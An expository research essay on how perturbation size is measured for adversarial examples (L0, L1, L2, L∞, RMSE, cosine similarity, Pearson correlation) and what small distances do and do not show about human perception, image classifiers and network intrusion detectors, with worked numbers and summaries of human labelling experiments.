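# Perturbation-size metrics for adversarial examples, and what a small distance shows about similarity to people, detectors and network traffic

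## What counts as a small change, and similar to whom

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, while the input should still resemble the original. In the best-known cases, someone changes the pixels of a photograph too faintly for a person to see, and an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes) switches from the right class to a wrong one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first demonstrations to 2004, on spam filters. The work on image classifiers that gave adversarial examples their name followed in 2013. Researchers have since altered speech, video, text, malware and network traffic for the same purpose.

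Papers on adversarial examples usually report the size of a change as the distance between the original and altered inputs. This distance is easy to compute, but readers can easily infer too much from it. A small value does not by itself show that nobody would notice the change, that a classifier should treat the two inputs alike, or that a detector would let the altered one through. For network traffic, it also does not show that the altered traffic could really occur or would still serve its purpose.

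### The formal definition

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write the usual definition as three conditions. Call the original input x, its correct class c, the altered input x′ and the model F. Then x′ is an adversarial example when

F(x) = c,  F(x′) ≠ c,  and  D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

An adversarial example x′ is an altered input that the model gets wrong, even though it is close to an original input x that the model gets right. The function D measures the distance between the two inputs, and the budget ε is the largest distance that a test allows. The difference x′ − x is the perturbation, written δ. The most common choices of D are Lp norms, which measure the size of δ. L0 counts the changed entries, L2 is the Euclidean length, and L∞ is the largest change to any single entry.

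Not every paper imposes all three conditions. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that some skip the requirement that the model classify x correctly. If only the final label has to be wrong, the 20% of images that a classifier with 80% accuracy already gets wrong need no change, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Including these images as zero distances lowers the reported average.

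The distance budget is there to keep the true class of x′ the same as the original's. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remark in passing in *Position* that replacing a cat with a dog "is not an interesting attack". The model would be right to answer "dog". Carlini and colleagues state the underlying assumption that small changes under D don't alter the true class. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for robust classifiers, takes its budgets from earlier literature on the same understanding, that the true label "should stay the same".

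That "should" is an assumption, because nothing in the inequality refers to cats. D and ε are a computable stand-in for "similar", and researchers have to choose both. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) treats the two choices separately. It reports that 12 of 22 publications on robustness at three conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for a single threshold, so their readers could not see how another value of ε would have changed the results.

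Some definitions of adversarial examples don't use a distance. The glossary in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues counts any modified sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, still compares the modified sample with the original, but replaces D(x, x′) ≤ ε with g(x′) = g(x), where g returns the true label. This version covers rotation, blur and other changes after which a picture of a cat still shows a cat. The new condition is harder to check, because a computer can evaluate D millions of times an hour, whereas evaluating g requires human experts or careful physical measurement.

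### Four meanings of "similar"

Sharif and colleagues call similarity ambiguous, since two images may be similar because both contain the colour blue, or because nobody can tell them apart. Four meanings of similarity matter for adversarial examples.

- An observer cannot tell the two inputs apart. "Imperceptible" belongs here, and it is a finding about people under stated viewing conditions.
- An observer gives both inputs the same label. A visibly speckled photograph of a cat passes this test and fails the one above.
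- A detector treats both alike. The judge is now a piece of software, and the evidence is its verdict on each input.
- Both do the same thing in the world. An altered piece of malware still runs, and an altered spam email still sells whatever it was selling.

Researchers sometimes take a small distance to mean that the correct label hasn't changed, and sometimes that people wouldn't notice the change. The assumption that Carlini and colleagues describe concerns only the label. *DASH* (2025) says the distance "measures the imperceptibility of the perturbation", a much stronger reading of the same inequality, though it then acknowledges that norms may not match human perception. The stronger reading was already doubtful for many tests in 2018, when Gilmer, Adams and colleagues observed in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that perturbations in recent papers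 were usually large enough to see. A test with a visible perturbation can still be a good test of whether the model keeps the right label, but not of whether anyone would notice the change.

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish two versions of "an observer cannot tell". In the stricter one, nobody can detect the change by comparing the input with the original, while in the looser one the input only has to look real on its own. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation of adversarial images made without a norm limit, builds on the looser version, in which a person who sees only the altered image does not perceive it as modified. Which version applies depends on whether the observer can see the original. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, trace the usual demand for small changes to an imagined "inspector" who screens suspicious items before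 they reach the classifier, and they admit that a real inspector may never see the original.

Sometimes nobody inspects the input. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright filter. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate obvious cropping as long as the fight is watchable. The fourth meaning matters here, and pixel distance is nearly irrelevant. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about malware, which must keep its behaviour but need not stay close to the original file. Vassilev and colleagues report a case from the field in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple image edits, with no sign of the optimisation methods that academic papers study.

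### Near without looking alike, alike without being near

Here, for now, "similar" means similar to a human eye. Sharif and colleagues ask whether the condition D(x, x′) ≤ ε is necessary for similarity and whether it is sufficient. It is *necessary* if every pair that looks alike satisfies it, and *sufficient* if every pair that satisfies it looks alike. A good stand-in for similarity would be both necessary and sufficient.

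Two images can look alike to a person even when the distance between them is large. Sharif and colleagues slightly shift or rotate 32-by-32-pixel colour images of a dog and a horse. A person still sees a dog and a horse, but a neural network classifies the altered images as a cat and a truck. Each altered image is far from its original by all three norms. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values differ, the Euclidean distance is at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the largest change to a single value is at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. A defence designed only for small distances would not have been tested on these images.

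For the other direction, *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) has a neat pair of photographs, one of the Alps and one of a koala. Each carries a perturbation with an L∞ size of 16. The change to the Alps is plain to see, and the change to the koala is not. Yet the Alps perturbation has the *smaller* Euclidean length. Now try to pick one L2 budget for both. Any ε generous enough to admit the invisible koala change also admits the visible Alps change, so nearness is not sufficient. Any ε strict enough to shut out the Alps shuts out the koala as well, so nearness is not necessary either. No value in between gets both right. (Sharif and colleagues went further and showed in user studies that people may even give a nearby image a different label.)

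A separate budget for each image would fix the problem for this pair, but the need for one reflects a general limitation: a norm gives δ the same size whichever image it is added to. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) argues that whether people detect a perturbation depends on where it is applied, so no norm can reproduce human perceptual distance exactly. It also grants that perturbations with a small norm are often invisible, which seems right and explains why norms have remained in use as a substitute for perceptual distance. However, a small norm does not guarantee that a perturbation is invisible, and an attacker can look for the exceptions.

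Adversarial examples also show that a small distance between two inputs does not guarantee that a model will give them the same label. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) reverses the usual definition, requiring D(x, x′) to be at least some large value while the model's label stays the same. The resulting images look obviously different from the originals, but the network is still likely to put them in the original class.

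This claim is easy to confuse with a similarly worded one about models. Rando and colleagues call resistance to norm-limited perturbations "necessary" but "not sufficient" for robustness. A robust model must withstand tiny changes, but a model that withstands them may still fail on rotations. Carlini and colleagues hold that a model that fails under a norm limit will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. This is hard to dispute for photographs, since an attacker who supplies the image file can set any pixel. It is less obvious for network traffic, where the altered numbers may describe traffic that no computer could send.

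### Detectors, and the path from packets to a verdict

"Detector" has two uses in this literature. An intrusion detector classifies network traffic as benign or malicious, and the ones discussed here learned to do this from data. An adversarial-input detector is a separate check that tries to tell altered inputs from ordinary ones, however the main model classifies them. A single system can contain both. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) pairs an intrusion detector based on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with two adversarial-input detectors. Both adversarial-input detectors performed strongly, but their thresholds were calibrated with one dataset, and they were tested against one family of attacks, with no attacker who optimised against the detectors themselves. A report that an altered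 input went undetected is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the detector, because the input can evade the intrusion detector and still be flagged by an adversarial-input detector.

An image classifier receives pixels more or less directly, whereas an intrusion detector receives a summary of network traffic produced in several steps.

The first step groups packets into flows. Wu (2026), in *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP*, defines a flow as the packets that share a source address, a destination address, two port numbers and a protocol. Grouping both directions gives a two-way conversation. The designer must also decide when a flow ends. *Self-Supervised Transformer-based Contrastive Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) uses a 120-second timeout and keeps only the first 32 packets, whereas *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) computes its features over a 10-second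 sliding window. The same conversation can therefore have different feature values in different systems.

Next, a program turns each flow into a feature vector, a fixed list of numbers such as duration, packet count and byte count. *ML Defender* writes this as x_f = g(P_f, W), where the function g takes the flow's packets P_f and the window W and outputs 40 numbers. The usual tool is CICFlowMeter, whose feature set Wu calls the de facto standard. It treats the first packet's direction as "forward" and calculates more than 80 statistics, many separately for each direction, according to *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025).

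In the next step, cleaning, *ConCap* (2025) deletes addresses and timestamps and replaces each port number with 0, 1 or 2, for well-known, registered and dynamic ports. Web traffic on port 80 and email on port 25 both use well-known ports, so the distance between them on that feature becomes zero. A distance of zero between two vectors therefore doesn't show that the traffic was the same.

Scaling is the last step before the classifier, and it can make a large change in the raw features look small. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, takes 82 features per flow, compresses them with a logarithm, and divides each by its standard deviation so that byte counts do not dominate the other features. Zaro then sets an L∞ budget on these scaled values for the 42 features that an attacker could plausibly control. In raw units, a budget of ε = 0.2 allows a typical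 feature to grow by a factor of 1.9 (between 1.4 and 2.8 for the middle half of the features), so a flow of 1,000 bytes could become one of about 1,900. At ε = 0.5 the typical factor is 5.0, and Zaro uses that budget only as a stress test. The classifier turns the scaled vector into a score, and the system raises an alarm when the score is above a cut-off, which Zaro sets so that about 1% of benign flows trigger an alarm.

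All these distances are measured in feature space, the space of the lists of numbers that the model receives. Packets belong to traffic space, which the general literature calls "problem space". A feature vector is valid if some real traffic could produce it, and a change is function-preserving if the traffic afterwards still achieves what the original did. A small ε guarantees neither property. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies in which attack methods from continuous domains such as images produced infeasible examples when applied to security data. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, the perturbations lost effectiveness once the researchers saved the traffic as packet captures and read it back in.

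### How the norms became standard

Zaro's L∞ budget comes from image research, where three norms were already in wide use by 2016. According to Carlini and Wagner, Szegedy's team used L2 in the first work on adversarial examples for image classifiers, Ian Goodfellow's team argued for L∞, and Nicolas Papernot's team argued for L0. Carlini and Wagner built an attack for each norm, largely because existing work had used one of the three. They wrote that no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity, and they left the search for a better one to future research.

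Convenience was another major reason for using these norms. *Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes them as a simple and elegant calculation that fits easily inside an optimisation problem, and adds that L∞ has the advantage of not depending on image resolution. Older spam research used a measure closer to the fourth meaning of "similar", a cost function that measured how much of its purpose an altered email had lost. That is arguably the better approach, but it is much harder to compute.

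By 2019, researchers often used pixel norms out of habit. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. Of those 27, 20% assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception well, 50% used them because other papers did, and the rest offered no justification. The survey covers prominent papers from the field's first years, which later researchers copied, but it doesn't show current practice.

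*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a study of medical scans, still names L2 and L∞ as the common norms for limiting the size of a perturbation. It also lists imperceptibility to human observers as a separate requirement.

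## How the distance between an original and a changed input is calculated

A model receives each input as a list of d numbers, so the perturbation δ is also a list of d numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so d is 3,072. If every value runs from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (the maximum), each entry of δ lies between −1 and 1. A distance reduces these 3,072 entries to one number, and common formulas discard different information in doing so.

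### The Lp norms

One formula covers most of the family. Carlini and Wagner write it as

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p).

The ℓp norm takes the absolute value of each entry in the difference between the two inputs, raises it to the power p, adds up the results, and takes the p-th root of the total. As p grows, the largest entries count for more. The root has to come last, but *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) prints it inside the sum, which would turn every norm into L1. This is presumably a typesetting error, since the paper's results differ between values of p.

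Four members of the family matter in practice.

- L0, the count of changed entries, does not depend on the size of any change, so a shift from 0.50 to 0.51 counts the same as a shift from 0 to 1. (Strictly speaking L0 is not a norm, because doubling δ should double its norm, and here it changes nothing.)
- L1 = |δ₁| + … + |δ_d| is the total absolute change. It does not depend on how that total divides among the entries.
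- L2 = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) is the Euclidean length. Because of the squares, one change of 0.2 weighs as much as four changes of 0.1, and the final figure does not reveal which of the two occurred.
- L∞ = max |δᵢ| is the largest single change. Every other entry could be zero, or could equal the largest, without affecting it.

L0 is a count of changes, so it depends on whether pixels or colour values are counted. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs. The L0 for an earlier attack, which they compare with their own, counts each colour value separately. If every value in a 1,024-pixel colour image changes, L0 is 1,024 by the first convention and 3,072 by the second.

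Counting how many parts of an input changed does not show how much each part changed. In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) study detectors for a car's internal network. They argue that Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ, does not fully capture how much a message's meaning has changed, and they object to its use in an earlier study of Longari's. Flipping the top bit of an eight-bit number changes it by 128 and flipping the bottom bit changes it by 1, but the Hamming distance is 1 in both cases.

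Here are three perturbations of the 3,072-value image, chosen so that their L2 norms agree.

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value changed by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 values changed by 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All 3,072 values changed by about 0.018 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1 | 0.018 |

The first perturbation changes one colour value of one pixel from zero to its maximum. The last changes every value in the image by 4.6 on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file. An L2 budget of 1 allows all three perturbations, but an L∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) allows only the last, and an L1 budget of 4 allows only the first. Calling a perturbation "small" therefore tells readers very little unless the paper also names the norm.

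The figures in the table don't depend on where the changes fall, so they would be the same whether the hundred changes of 0.1 formed a 10-by-10 block or were scattered over the whole picture. Lp norms also weight all entries equally, unlike the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the data normally vary.

### Same norm, different perturbation

The examples in the table are artificial, but real attacks produce the same ambiguity. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) holds the L1 size fixed and examines how the change is spread. It measures the spread by "effective support", ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂², which is roughly the number of entries that account for most of the change. For the three perturbations in the table, the effective support is 1, 100 and 3,072.

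One test on a standard photograph classifier compared adversarial examples from an ordinary L1 attack with examples generated under an extra rule that no value may change by more than 4/255. The two examples in each pair matched to within 0.25% in L1 size but differed in how the change was spread across values. Without the rule, the median largest change was 0.457, nearly half the full range, and the median effective support was 215 values. With the rule, the median largest change was 0.016 and the median effective support was 1,770 values.

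Such attacks mostly don't need concentrated changes to work. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, Shirian and colleagues found that capped attacks kept a median of 97% of the uncapped success rate, while the largest change fell by a median of 80%. Results varied more for models trained on adversarial examples. Against two of them, one attack kept 95% of its success only when the cap was removed altogether.

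A norm measures the size of an existing perturbation, and when used as a budget, it also influences which perturbations an attack finds. Duhme and colleagues studied this second role on nine image classifiers and four datasets by varying p between the usual values of 1 and 2 in steps of 0.05. A fixed ε means different things for different p, so each time they chose the ε at which the model's accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. This made the attacks equally damaging, so the remaining difference between them was the shape of the perturbations.

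They measured a perturbation's shape by its sparsity and its smoothness. Sparsity is the degree to which a few entries account for most of the change. They measured it with the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, and the Hoyer measure, (√d − L1/L2) / (√d − 1), which is 1, 0.83 and 0 for the three perturbations in the table. Smoothness is the degree to which neighbouring values change together. Two of their three smoothness measures are based on how much a perturbation changes when a filter smooths it.

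Duhme and colleagues found that sparsity peaked near p = 1.3, although p = 1 is usually expected to give the sparsest perturbations. For models trained on adversarial examples, that peak was the highest sparsity in the whole range. Smoothness rose with p but levelled off at about 1.4, so raising p further reduced sparsity without making the perturbations smoother. They judged values of p from 1.3 to 1.5 to be the best compromise. The best values for convolutional networks, an older design that builds up a picture from small patches, clustered tightly around 1.3. Those for transformers, a newer design that relates all parts of the picture to each other, were mostly 1.4 to 1.5 and varied more.

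I would trust the plateau in smoothness more than the peak in sparsity. The

 attack algorithm has to change between p = 1 and p = 1.01, because the one for arbitrary p does not work at exactly 1, and the two algorithms gave noticeably different sparsity at almost the same p. Duhme and colleagues name this as the main reason why sparsity does not simply rise towards p = 1. Their result is still a fair warning against reading "L1 attack" as "sparse attack".

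### What the number of values does to a distance

For any perturbation with d entries,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

L2 is never smaller than L∞, because the square of the largest entry is one of the terms under the root in L2. It is also never more than √d times L∞, where d is the number of input values, because there are d terms under the root and none exceeds that square. The table of three perturbations shows both limits. Changing a single value makes L2 and L∞ equal, and changing all 3,072 values by the same amount makes L2 √3,072 (about 55.4) times L∞.

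An L∞ budget limits the change to each value, so the L2 distance it allows grows with the size of the input. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical images, tests five L∞ budgets, of which 8/255 is the middle one. That budget allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74 on a 32-by-32 colour image and up to 12.2 on a 224-by-224 colour image, which has 150,528 values.

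An L2 distance can also consist of many tiny changes. An L2 of 1, spread evenly over 150,528 values, shifts each by about two thirds of one step out of 255, which is too little for an ordinary image file to store. Carlini and Wagner report that, on photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, they could change the classifier's answer by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. If every colour value in such a photograph moves by one step, the L2 is 2.03, about twice the L2 of changing a single colour value from zero to full strength.

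Root-mean-square error (RMSE) removes the growth by averaging the squares before taking the root:

RMSE = √((δ₁² + … + δ_d²) / d) = ‖δ‖₂ / √d.

A change of 8/255 to every value has an RMSE of 0.031 at either image size. Li and colleagues describe a version that divides L2 by d instead of √d, and warn that it may understate the distortion when d is large. This version does understate the same uniform change, giving 0.00057 on the small image and 0.00008 on the large one. Carlini and Wagner call L2 the "root-mean-square" distance in passing, but their formula does no averaging, and on a 3,072-value image L2 is 55 times the RMSE.

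Like L2, RMSE does not show whether a change is concentrated in a few values or spread across many. All three perturbations in the table have an RMSE of 0.018. RMSE also gives a lower result for the same local change in a larger image. Changing one value by 1 gives an RMSE of 0.018 in the small image and 0.0026 in the large one, because the average includes many more unchanged values.

An L2 distance is nearly meaningless without d, the number of values in the input, and the range of each value. *Extending XReason* (2025), a study of network traffic, reports an average Euclidean distance of 1.67 between original and adversarial samples and concludes that "only small perturbations were needed". A distance of 1.67 is 3% of the greatest possible distance (55.4) for an image of 3,072 values between 0 and 1, but more than half of the greatest possible distance (3.16) for a flow described by ten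 features in the same range. Scaling the values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, as Curl and colleagues do before feeding images to their models, doubles every L1, L2 and L∞ distance.

Some papers divide the size of the perturbation by the size of the original input. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) uses ‖δ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂ as its budget. This makes the result independent of units, but the same perturbation then counts for more on a dark image. For a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 on an image with 3,072 values, the ratio is 3.6% if the image's root-mean-square value is 0.5, and 18% if it is 0.1.

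### Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation

Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation are similarity scores, so higher means more alike. Cosine similarity is

cos(x, x′) = (x₁x′₁ + … + x_d x′_d) / (‖x‖₂ · ‖x′‖₂).

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the original and changed inputs, with each input's list of numbers treated as an arrow from the origin. It is the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of the arrows' lengths, so it doesn't depend on those lengths. For x = (100, 1) and x′ = (200, 2), the dot product is 100 × 200 + 1 × 2 = 20,002. The product of the lengths is √10,001 × √40,004, which is also 20,002, so the similarity is exactly 1. The Euclidean distance is √(100² + 1²), or about 100. If the entries were packets and seconds, the second conversation would have twice as many packets over twice the time, but its cosine similarity to the first would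 still be 1.

Large entries dominate cosine similarity unless the features are rescaled first. For example, the cosine similarity between (100, 1) and (100, 10) is 0.996, even though the second entry grows tenfold.

An image and its perturbed version almost always have a high cosine similarity. If the relative size r = ‖δ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂ is below 1, the cosine similarity is at least √(1 − r²). For the image with a root-mean-square value of 0.5, any perturbation with L2 = 1 leaves a cosine similarity above 0.999. Here, "0.999" sounds more impressive than the L2 figure but adds no further evidence of closeness.

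Pearson correlation subtracts each list's own mean first and then takes the cosine:

r(x, x′) = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(x′ᵢ − x̄′) / (√Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · √Σ(x′ᵢ − x̄′)²).

The correlation therefore does not change when a constant is added to every entry or when every entry is multiplied by the same positive number. Between (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13), the correlation is exactly 1, although the cosine similarity is 0.949 and the L2 distance is 17.3. Adding 0.2 to every value of a 3,072-value image also gives a correlation of 1, with an L2 distance of 11.1, provided no resulting value exceeds 1. The formula divides by zero if an image is completely uniform, and for lists of only two entries the result can only be 1 or −1.

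Papers in this field also use Pearson correlation for comparisons other than between an input and its altered copy. Curl and colleagues correlate their metrics with each other across thousands of test configurations. For transformers, L2 and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is a logarithm of the inverse of the RMSE, have a Pearson correlation of −0.92. Their rank correlation, which depends only on order, is −1.00. The two correlations differ because PSNR falls along a curve as L2 rises, and Pearson correlation measures only how well a straight line fits.

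*NetDiffuser* (2026) uses it differently, on network traffic. It calculates a table of correlations between features for a set of real samples and another for a set of adversarial samples, then takes the difference between the two tables. A small difference shows that the features correlate similarly in both sets. It doesn't limit the distance between any one flow and its altered version, because adding the same large constant to a feature in every flow would leave the correlations unchanged.

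### Which number a paper reports

Two papers can use the same norm on the same images and still report figures that are not comparable, most often because one reports the budget (the maximum perturbation size allowed) and the other reports the measured size. Shirian and colleagues note that an attack may use substantially less than its budget, so they matched their pairs by the measured L1 size of each perturbation. Curl and colleagues set the budget in L∞ and report the measured L2 size separately.

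An average distance also depends on which inputs it includes. Curl and colleagues calculate L2 once for each attack setting, whether or not the altered images fool the target model. Carlini and Wagner average over successful attacks only. When they compared ways to set up an attack on handwritten digits, one set-up had a mean L2 of 2.93 and a success rate of 18% in the hardest version of the task, while another had a mean of 6.03 and a success rate of 100%. The lower mean doesn't show that the first set-up was better, because it leaves out the 82% of cases where the attack failed, and those probably needed larger changes.

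Traffic research also tends to average distances over successful attacks only. *PLAA* (2026) averages its scores for the difference between adversarial and original traffic over the traffic that evaded detection. These averages describe the successes reasonably well, but not the method's effect on traffic in general. Shirian and colleagues guard against this problem in part of their study by comparing two conditions only on images where both attacks succeeded.

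A mean can also hide the extremes. An L∞ budget is a maximum twice over, since it limits every entry of every input. Longari and colleagues report something that looks similar and is much weaker, which they call aggregate perturbation:

AP = (‖δ₁‖∞ + ‖δ₂‖∞ + … + ‖δ_N‖∞) / N.

Here δᵢ is the whole perturbation of the i-th malicious packet, and N is the number of malicious packets in the test set. AP is the largest change to any single field in a packet, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all N packets. An AP of 0.13 could mean that the largest change is 0.13 in every packet, or that 13 packets in a hundred have a field pushed across its entire range while the other 87 are unchanged. An L∞ budget of 0.13 would rule out the second case.

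The reported AP values span most of the scale. In one test, the share of malicious packets that the detector caught fell from 78% to 65% with an AP that rounded to 0.0, though this average does not show that the change was imperceptible in every packet. In another, the share fell from 89% to 29%, but the AP was 0.79, so the most altered field moved, on average, across about four fifths of its range, which is not a small perturbation.

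Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the perturbation budget, up to a budget at which the attack always succeeds. The curve includes failed attacks, because an input still counts as correctly classified until the attack succeeds on it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) show in *Adversarial Frontiers* how much a single point on that curve can mislead. When they moved the L2 budget away from the benchmark's usual value on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking. They also point out that any distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the smallest one that would work, because a better attack may find a smaller one.

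### Why researchers still use norms

Habit and cheap computation explain part of why norms persist, but norms also do several things that the alternatives do badly.

Most attacks and many defences follow gradients, so it helps if the distance is differentiable. L2 is differentiable everywhere except at δ = 0. Carlini and Wagner note that L0 is not differentiable, since a count jumps from one whole number to the next. L∞ is only partly differentiable. If the two largest entries of δ are 0.5 and 0.499, the gradient acts on the first and is zero for the second, and reducing the first soon makes the second the largest. Carlini and Wagner had to replace L∞ with a penalty on all large entries at once.

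Norms also make claims testable, because anyone can check whether an example falls within a stated limit, which is harder with a standard such as "looks the same". Carlini and colleagues call norm-limited attackers a "highly limited" model of real ones, but still defend the definition for its precision. If researchers claim that a defence withstands every perturbation with an L2 of at most 1.5, a single counterexample within that limit refutes the claim. Adversarial examples with an L∞ below 0.1 would not necessarily refute it, because the inequality above allows their L2 to be as high as 5.5 on a 3,072-value image.

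The best argument for norms, to my mind, is

 that they permit proof. Consider a simple classifier that adds up the values with weights w₁ to w_d and decides by whether the score is positive. If no entry of δ exceeds ε, the score can change by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). With 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, that is 0.96. An image with a score of 1 is therefore safe against every perturbation within the budget, and nobody has to try them one by one. Neural networks are not this simple, so the bounds for them are looser, but the principle is the same.

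Such a proof is called a certificate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes certificates as rigorous but often conservative, so a model may withstand larger changes than anyone can prove. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that training on adversarial examples comes with no guarantee, and that researchers can measure its benefit only with the attacks they know. Certificates and attacks provide complementary evidence, since a certificate gives a distance within which no adversarial example exists, and a successful attack gives a distance at which one does.

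A certificate holds only for the norm and inputs it was computed for. Carlini and colleagues stress that a proof about a specific set of examples does not apply to any other example. To cover an L∞ budget of ε, an L2 certificate needs a radius of ε√d, where d is the number of features that can change. For the 42 features that Zaro allowed an attacker to alter, an L∞ budget of 0.2 requires an L2 radius of about 1.3.

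*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) states its certificates in L2 but its attack budgets in L∞. After conversion, the certificates covered a small L∞ budget for a substantial fraction of samples, about 65% on one dataset, and the paper warns against describing this as full coverage. Certifying its method directly in L∞ remains an open problem.

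## Whether people notice changes that the norms call small

A certificate guarantees a model's output within a given distance of an input, but only experiments with people can show how they perceive changes within that distance. The results depend heavily on whether people are asked to name the object, compare the picture with its original, or judge the picture by itself. A perturbation can affect their answers in one of these tasks but not in another.

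### Naming the object

In 2018, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people in the United States to choose one of ten labels for each of a series of small pictures. Each participant labelled 25 pictures of a single type: unaltered originals, versions altered to fool a neural network, or versions altered to fool both the network and people. The researchers doubted that asking people directly how similar two images were would reveal much. Instead, they reasoned that if different people give an image and its altered copy different labels, the two are not perceptually similar.

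They ran the experiment separately for each of three norms. The percentages below are the average shares of correct labels.

| Distance | Participants | Originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool the network and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4–5% of pixels | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 = 6 | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ = 0.1 | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 pictures were handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. A member of the team edited 75 of them by hand, changing 4.48% of the pixels (about 35) on average. None of the edited digits got its correct label in a majority vote. Participants were nearly as confident about these digits (4.19 on a scale from 1 to 5) as about the originals (4.47), so most of them evidently saw a different digit clearly. People read the versions that fooled only the network almost perfectly, even though those differed from their originals by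 slightly more, 4.90%.

For L2 and L∞, the images were 32-by-32 colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and a computer generated the alterations. Here people lost confidence as well as accuracy. Average confidence was 4.31 for the originals and 2.97 for the human-fooling images at L2 = 6, and the L∞ figures were similar. Accuracy stayed above the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels, so many participants could still make out the object.

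At L∞ = 0.1, even the images designed to fool only the network lowered people's accuracy, from 91% to 79%. At L2 = 6, the corresponding drop, from 93% to 89%, was not statistically significant, and Sharif and colleagues concluded that 6 is a reasonable bound for L2 attacks. The evidence for that conclusion is weak because a comparison between groups of 25 and 38 people could easily miss a real difference of a few percentage points.

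The experiment shows what changes these budgets allow, not what attacks usually produce. Sharif and colleagues say that the adversarial examples in earlier papers may well be imperceptible, since factors other than the norm also shape them. An attacker who only wants to fool a model has no reason to make people see a different animal. The possibility of such a change matters more to defenders, because a model trained to keep its answer everywhere within the budget will also keep it for pictures in which people now see something else.

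Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, built pictures of exactly this kind. In an ordinary adversarial example, the model's answer changes although the true label has not. In what they call an invariance-based adversarial example, the true label changes and the model's answer does not:

F(x′) = F(x),  but  g(x′) ≠ g(x),

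where F is the model and g returns the true label.

A simple example is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel pure black or pure white, with the cut-off at 0.5. This step removes most small changes, which makes the classifier very resistant to L∞ perturbations. But a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to a person can become identical once the faint strokes are gone, and the classifier must then give them the same label. In the extreme case, a classifier that gave every input the same label would be useless, even though no perturbation could change its output.

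To test real classifiers, Jacobsen and colleagues altered 100 handwritten digits under each of two norms and showed them, mixed with unaltered digits, to 40 people. Nearly everyone read the unaltered digits correctly. Under L0, where the alterations changed 25.9 pixels on average, at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new label for 48 of the 100 digits and on the old label for 34. Under L∞, with a budget of 0.3, the counts were 14 and 74. The paper gives overall success rates of 55% for L0 and 21% for L∞, which apparently count the most common answer even where less than 70% of viewers agreed.

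Jacobsen and colleagues then gave six classifiers the digits that people had relabelled. On the L∞ digits, the classifiers almost always kept the old label. One classifier matched the human label on one digit, and the others never matched it. On the L0 digits, an undefended classifier agreed with people 54% of the time, while one built to resist L0 perturbations agreed only 38% of the time. The L0 result supports the claim that resistance to small perturbations can make a model worse at following real changes, but the L∞ result doesn't, because the undefended classifier also scored 0% on those digits.

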